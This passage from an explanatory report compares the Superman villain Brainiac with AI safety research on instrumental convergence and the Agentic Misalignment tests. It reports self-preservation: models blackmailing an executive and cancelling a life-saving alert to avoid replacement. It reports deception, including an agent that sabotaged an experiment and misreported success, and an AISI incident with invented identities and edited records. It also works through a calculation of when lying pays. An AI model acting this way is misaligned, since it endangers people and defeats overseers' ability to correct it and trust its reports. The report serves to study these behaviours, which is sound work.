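Johns's Brainiac steals a civilization's knowledge and a sample city, then destroys the planet to make the knowledge more valuable. The Brainiac in "Stolen Memories" has the same motive. That motive is odd enough that coincidence seems unlikely, but without a statement from Johns about the series, the borrowing is unconfirmed. The claim that Johns took up the 1996 version is therefore at most half right, because he rejected that version's origin for Brainiac even if he borrowed the motive.

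### The Kryptonian AI of 2024

The closest successor is the Brainiac in the second season of the animated series *My Adventures with Superman* (2024), again an artificial intelligence from Krypton, voiced by Michael Emerson. According to the fan encyclopedia Fandom, it ran Krypton's cities, ships and technology. This Krypton is an empire that has started a war it can't win, and Jor-El leads the ceasefire talks. Brainiac is enraged by the prospect of peace and afraid that the Kryptonians will decommission it, so it destroys the planet on the day they are due to announce the truce.

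The later Brainiac is a much plainer case of self-preservation than the 1996 version, which no one on Krypton proposes to switch off. The later version also causes a disaster instead of hiding a natural one. The comparison with Skynet, which turns on humanity when its operators try to shut it down, fits the later Brainiac better, if it fits either.

Their plans for afterwards also differ. The 1996 Brainiac takes a record of Krypton and does not want to return, while the new one wants its empire back on its own terms. It therefore has a use for living Kryptonians as soldiers. It has raised Superman's cousin Kara to think of it as her father and to believe that the strong may take what they want. Bubbleblabber's review of the episode "The Machine Who Would Be Empire" calls her indoctrinated and a pawn. The review also finds the imperial ambition relatively fresh for a character who usually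 manipulates people to collect things.

A computer that runs Krypton, opposes Jor-El and outlives everyone it served closely resembles Burnett's idea, and the writers of a Superman cartoon almost certainly knew the earlier cartoon. A debt is therefore likely, but Fandom credits only Binder and Plastino's original, and the evidence is weaker than Morrison's plain statement.

### *Man of Tomorrow*

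Brainiac will next appear in James Gunn's live-action film *Man of Tomorrow*, which opens on 9 July 2027. Cassidy (2026) reports in *Man Of Tomorrow Casting Director On "Out Of The Box" Lars Eidinger* that the German actor Lars Eidinger plays him as the lead villain. It is the character's first appearance in the film universe that Gunn oversees. Cassidy calls this Brainiac a "super-smart cyborg", which would fit either a Kryptonian or a Coluan origin. Gunn said in September 2026 that his universe "is not a Xerox of DC Comics", but he was answering a question about another character, the businessman Maxwell Lord (GamesRadar+, *James Gunn says the "DCU is not a Xerox of DC Comics"*).

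## How the story compares with theory and tests of real AI systems

None of the AI researchers discussed below was writing about Brainiac, so the parallels with the episode are this report's interpretation. Their work bears on whether a machine with some other purpose would try to survive, and whether it would deceive the people it works for. The episode treats these as one question.

### Why survival serves almost any goal

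In a 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro pointed out that a chess robot can't play chess once someone turns it off. If it judges every action by how much chess the action leads to, it will rate being turned off very low and try to prevent it, even if nobody built in a fear of death. For similar reasons, it will try to break into other machines and copy itself. The paper behind the talk, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them.

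The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate goals improve an agent's chances of success whatever its final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one, because an agent that still exists can keep working toward its final goal. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. He notes that people have no drive to file tax returns, but they file them because not filing would interfere with other things they want.

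On this account, Brainiac has a reason to survive even without a fear of death, because the explosion would interrupt its job. Bostrom adds that software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular machine, since what it needs to preserve is its goal. Brainiac behaves this way when it gives up its center on Krypton and later its beaten body without complaint, as a copy survives each time.

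Bostrom's companion thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The Council members assume otherwise when they cite Brainiac's vast knowledge as a reason to trust it. That knowledge is good evidence that Brainiac can interpret seismic data, but not of what it will do with the results.

### When does lying pay?

An AI with a reason to survive doesn't necessarily have a reason to lie, because whether lying helps depends on the odds. A small example with invented numbers can show this.

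Suppose an agent values only the archive. If it warns the Council, the archive has a 95 percent chance of getting off the planet, since the Council would probably let the copying continue but might not. If it lies, the chance is 99 percent. The agent therefore lies, even though the gain is only four percentage points, because it has no other goal that would count against lying.

The agent might also care about lives. If a warning would save 1,000 people on average and the lie would save nobody, warning is worth 0.95 + 1,000*v*, where *v* is the value of one life measured in archives. Lying is still worth 0.99. The two are equal when *v* is 0.04 ÷ 1,000, or 0.00004, so the agent warns the Council unless it values the archive at more than 25,000 lives.

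If a warning would save only ten people, the switch comes at 250 lives. If it would save nobody, there is no switch, and even an agent that cares deeply about Kryptonians will lie for a slightly better chance of saving the archive. Brainiac's claim that an evacuation would be futile amounts to setting the number of people saved to zero. The agent would then tell the truth only if it valued something else, such as honesty itself or the Council's right to decide how to spend its last day.

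The example also leaves out the risk that someone discovers the lie and destroys the archive, although Jor-El does get close enough to point a gun at Brainiac. If the chance of discovery and destruction is above about 4 percent, lying gives the archive a lower chance of survival than warning does, and even an agent that cares about nobody will tell the truth. Lying is the better strategy on Krypton partly because the Council depends on a single source and is unlikely to find out.

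### Models that could silence an alarm

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 large language models (the systems behind chatbots) from several developers. Salib (2025) describes the setup in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. Each model worked as an email agent in a simulated company, often with a harmless goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. From the emails it learned that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it that day, that colleagues had failed to change his mind, and that he was having an affair.

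Many of the models tried to blackmail him. Rates reached 96 percent for Claude Opus 4, but Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie* gives 12 percent for Meta's Llama 4.

Another scenario is closer to the Krypton story. Kyle is stuck in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and an automatic alert is about to go to the emergency services. The model can cancel the alert, an ability VentureBeat says was intended for drills. If it cancels the alert, Kyle dies and the replacement doesn't happen. Programmer Simon Willison's commentary *Agentic Misalignment*, named after the study, reproduces the results for ten models, each run 100 times. Five of these models also appear in its blackmail chart.

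| Model | Blackmailed Kyle | Canceled the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

Of the other five models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 never canceled the alert, GPT-4.5 canceled it in 7 percent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 22 percent, and the other two in over 80 percent. Lynch's team left out any model that canceled more than 1 percent of alerts when the scenario gave it no reason to let Kyle die. The high rates are therefore unlikely to come from models misunderstanding the controls.

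Like Brainiac, these models keep a warning from reaching the people who could respond to the danger. But Kyle is a threat to the model, and his death lets it avoid replacement. Nobody on Krypton is threatening Brainiac when it lies to the Council, and the deaths there are a side effect that it does nothing to prevent.

The study also gives some evidence on whether survival is a means or an end. In one version of the blackmail test, the replacement would have the same goals as the model it replaced. By Bostrom's reasoning, this should remove most of the reason to resist, but models still resorted to blackmail. Salib quotes written reasoning in which Claude Opus 4 objects that nobody could verify the promise of shared priorities and that a wipe would end its ability "to advance my mandate". This is an instrumental argument, much like the one Brainiac gives Jor-El. The quoted reasoning is weaker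 evidence than it looks, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behavior.

### The objection that the tests are contrived

Lynch's team acknowledged that they had closed off every other way for the models to reach their goals. They also worried about a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model might use the affair because the emails made it so prominent.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, sees a serious problem with scenarios built to produce blackmail. It argues that they show a model can blackmail but give little evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere. It also compares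 a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to hurt anyone offstage.

They suggest testing the same conflict with an innocuous cover story. If researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better, the model may waver between them, and nobody would interpret that as a threat to humanity.

Salib, a law professor, replies that the models were nudged less in this study than in earlier ones, where they were told that nothing except their goal mattered. In some versions the models had no assigned goal. He also points out that in the controls, with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, the models did not blackmail anyone, and only one model leaked company secrets, in a single run.

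The results for Claude Opus 4 also count against the actor comparison, at least in its simplest form. According to VentureBeat, the model blackmailed in 55.1 percent of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent when it concluded that it was in a test. A model that was only playing along with a story should blackmail more often when it thinks it is in a test. But the runs were sorted by what the model wrote about its situation. A model that had learned to behave well in tests would also show the same pattern, even if it had no lasting wish to survive.

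The controls show that the misconduct had a cause, which answers part of the objection. But the study tested models that had no good alternative, so it doesn't show what they would have done with one. Brainiac had one when it lied, because it could have told the Council the truth and asked to continue copying.

### What newer models do

The results in the table are from models released by mid-2025, and newer ones do much better on the same tests. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. *Narration-of-Thought* (June 2026) reported a rerun of the blackmail and espionage scenarios on four models, with and without a prompting method meant to improve ethical reasoning. No model took the harmful action, with or without the method. The paper attributes this to developers' training, which now teaches models to refuse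 these scenarios because they have been public for so long.

A score of zero may therefore mean that models have improved or only that they have learned this test. In Anthropic's own experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after training on artificial scenarios resembling the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes failures found in new simulations. In one, a model working as a research agent objects to an experiment, secretly swaps a file so that the experiment has no effect, and then reports that the run completed successfully. This is closer to Brainiac's polar shift report than blackmail is, because people who rely on a system for technical reports receive a reassuring one that is deliberately misleading. However, the model acted because it objected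 to the experiment, and its survival was not at stake. Most of the other models that interfered told the team what they had done. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models, because they had searched for scenarios that would make particular models fail.

### Deception outside a simulation

In July 2026, AISI ran a routine test of hacking ability in which AI agents had to solve a security challenge. It gave the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, was responsible for almost all of this activity. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, and edited its earlier activity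 to look harmless when someone challenged it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The agent acted dishonestly toward real people, though nobody had told it to deceive them. It was trying to solve the challenge, and deception was one of the methods it found. AISI says no agent tried to break out of the test environment, and nothing in the report suggests that this one was trying to avoid shutdown or replacement. The incident supports the idea that an AI system may deceive people to finish a job, but it doesn't show whether a system would do so to preserve itself.

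AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. The institute's early analysis was mixed, so play-acting may partly explain the agent's behavior.

### Can stories about AI affect AI models?

Language models learn from large amounts of text, including science fiction. If that text mostly shows AI systems deceiving people and resisting shutdown, a model may learn that AIs behave this way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training small language models from scratch and varying only what the training text said about AI. They then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions, one of which was harmful but would serve an AI's own interests, such as avoiding shutdown.

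The model trained on ordinary text picked the harmful action 45 percent of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI cut this to 31 percent. Adding enough artificial documents about misbehaving AI to make up about 1 percent of the text raised it to 51 percent. Adding the same amount about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 percent, a much larger effect. On a second set of questions, which the added documents hadn't been written to match, the bad examples had no effect, but the good ones still cut the rate from 40 percent to 6 percent.

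The effect of the bad examples also didn't last. After the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behavior early may make it easier to train away later.

Their models were far smaller than the leading ones, and answering a two-option question is very different from acting as an agent with email and tools. They also didn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the added documents included research papers and news articles as well as stories and film plots, and the filter removed safety research along with material about villains like HAL.

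Anthropic has investigated Claude's blackmail behavior. In the technical post *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that Claude's safety training had mostly covered ordinary chat and left gaps when it acted as an agent. They think that in those gaps Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. They write that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi* (2026) quotes a firmer statement from the company, which attributes the behavior to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

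Some of the evidence fits this well. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its training applied only to the Claude character. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

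But the improvement from good stories doesn't show that science fiction taught the model to blackmail, because such stories could also improve a model that had learned it from crime novels or news reports. Training on conversations in which Claude advises people about their own ethical dilemmas also worked very well, and those conversations weren't stories about AI. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know exactly what makes the stories effective. The role of science fiction is a plausible inference, but it is less certain than the quoted public statement suggests.

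Neither team measured the effect of any single work, so there is no evidence that "The Last Son of Krypton" has influenced a model. Their results do complicate the comparison with Brainiac. If models learned some of their behavior in the blackmail tests from stories about machines that fight to survive, they resemble Brainiac partly because they are imitating fiction. The resemblance then can't count as independent confirmation of Omohundro's argument, which is supposed to apply even to a chess robot that has learned nothing from such stories.

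### Where Brainiac fits the evidence

The story best matches research on AI in how Brainiac deceives. Honesty seems to stand in the way of its task, so it gives people a plausible account that keeps them from interfering. Researchers have seen similar deception in simulations and once on the live internet. Brainiac also argues that it must continue for the sake of its mission, as models argued in the blackmail tests.

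The fit is poorer in three respects:

- **Certainty.** Brainiac knows that the planet is doomed and that the people it deceives are real. Real models often have to guess whether they are in a test, and Claude's conduct varied sharply with its guess.
- **A single stable purpose.** Brainiac is still collecting knowledge years after Krypton is gone. The models in Anthropic's tests often got their goal from a line in their instructions, and small changes could alter what they did. Adding explicit safety rules cut one blackmail rate from 96 percent to 37, according to VentureBeat. Omohundro and Bostrom reason about agents with settled goals, so their argument describes Brainiac better than it describes these models.
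- **Sole control of a planet's data.** The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to fool could read the proposed code for himself, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems. The Council has nothing comparable to either check. Even the assistants that Timm's Siri comparison brings to mind don't control every other source their users might consult. In the alert scenario, a model does control the only warning that matters, but it covers one room, and Lynch's team had to design the situation that way.
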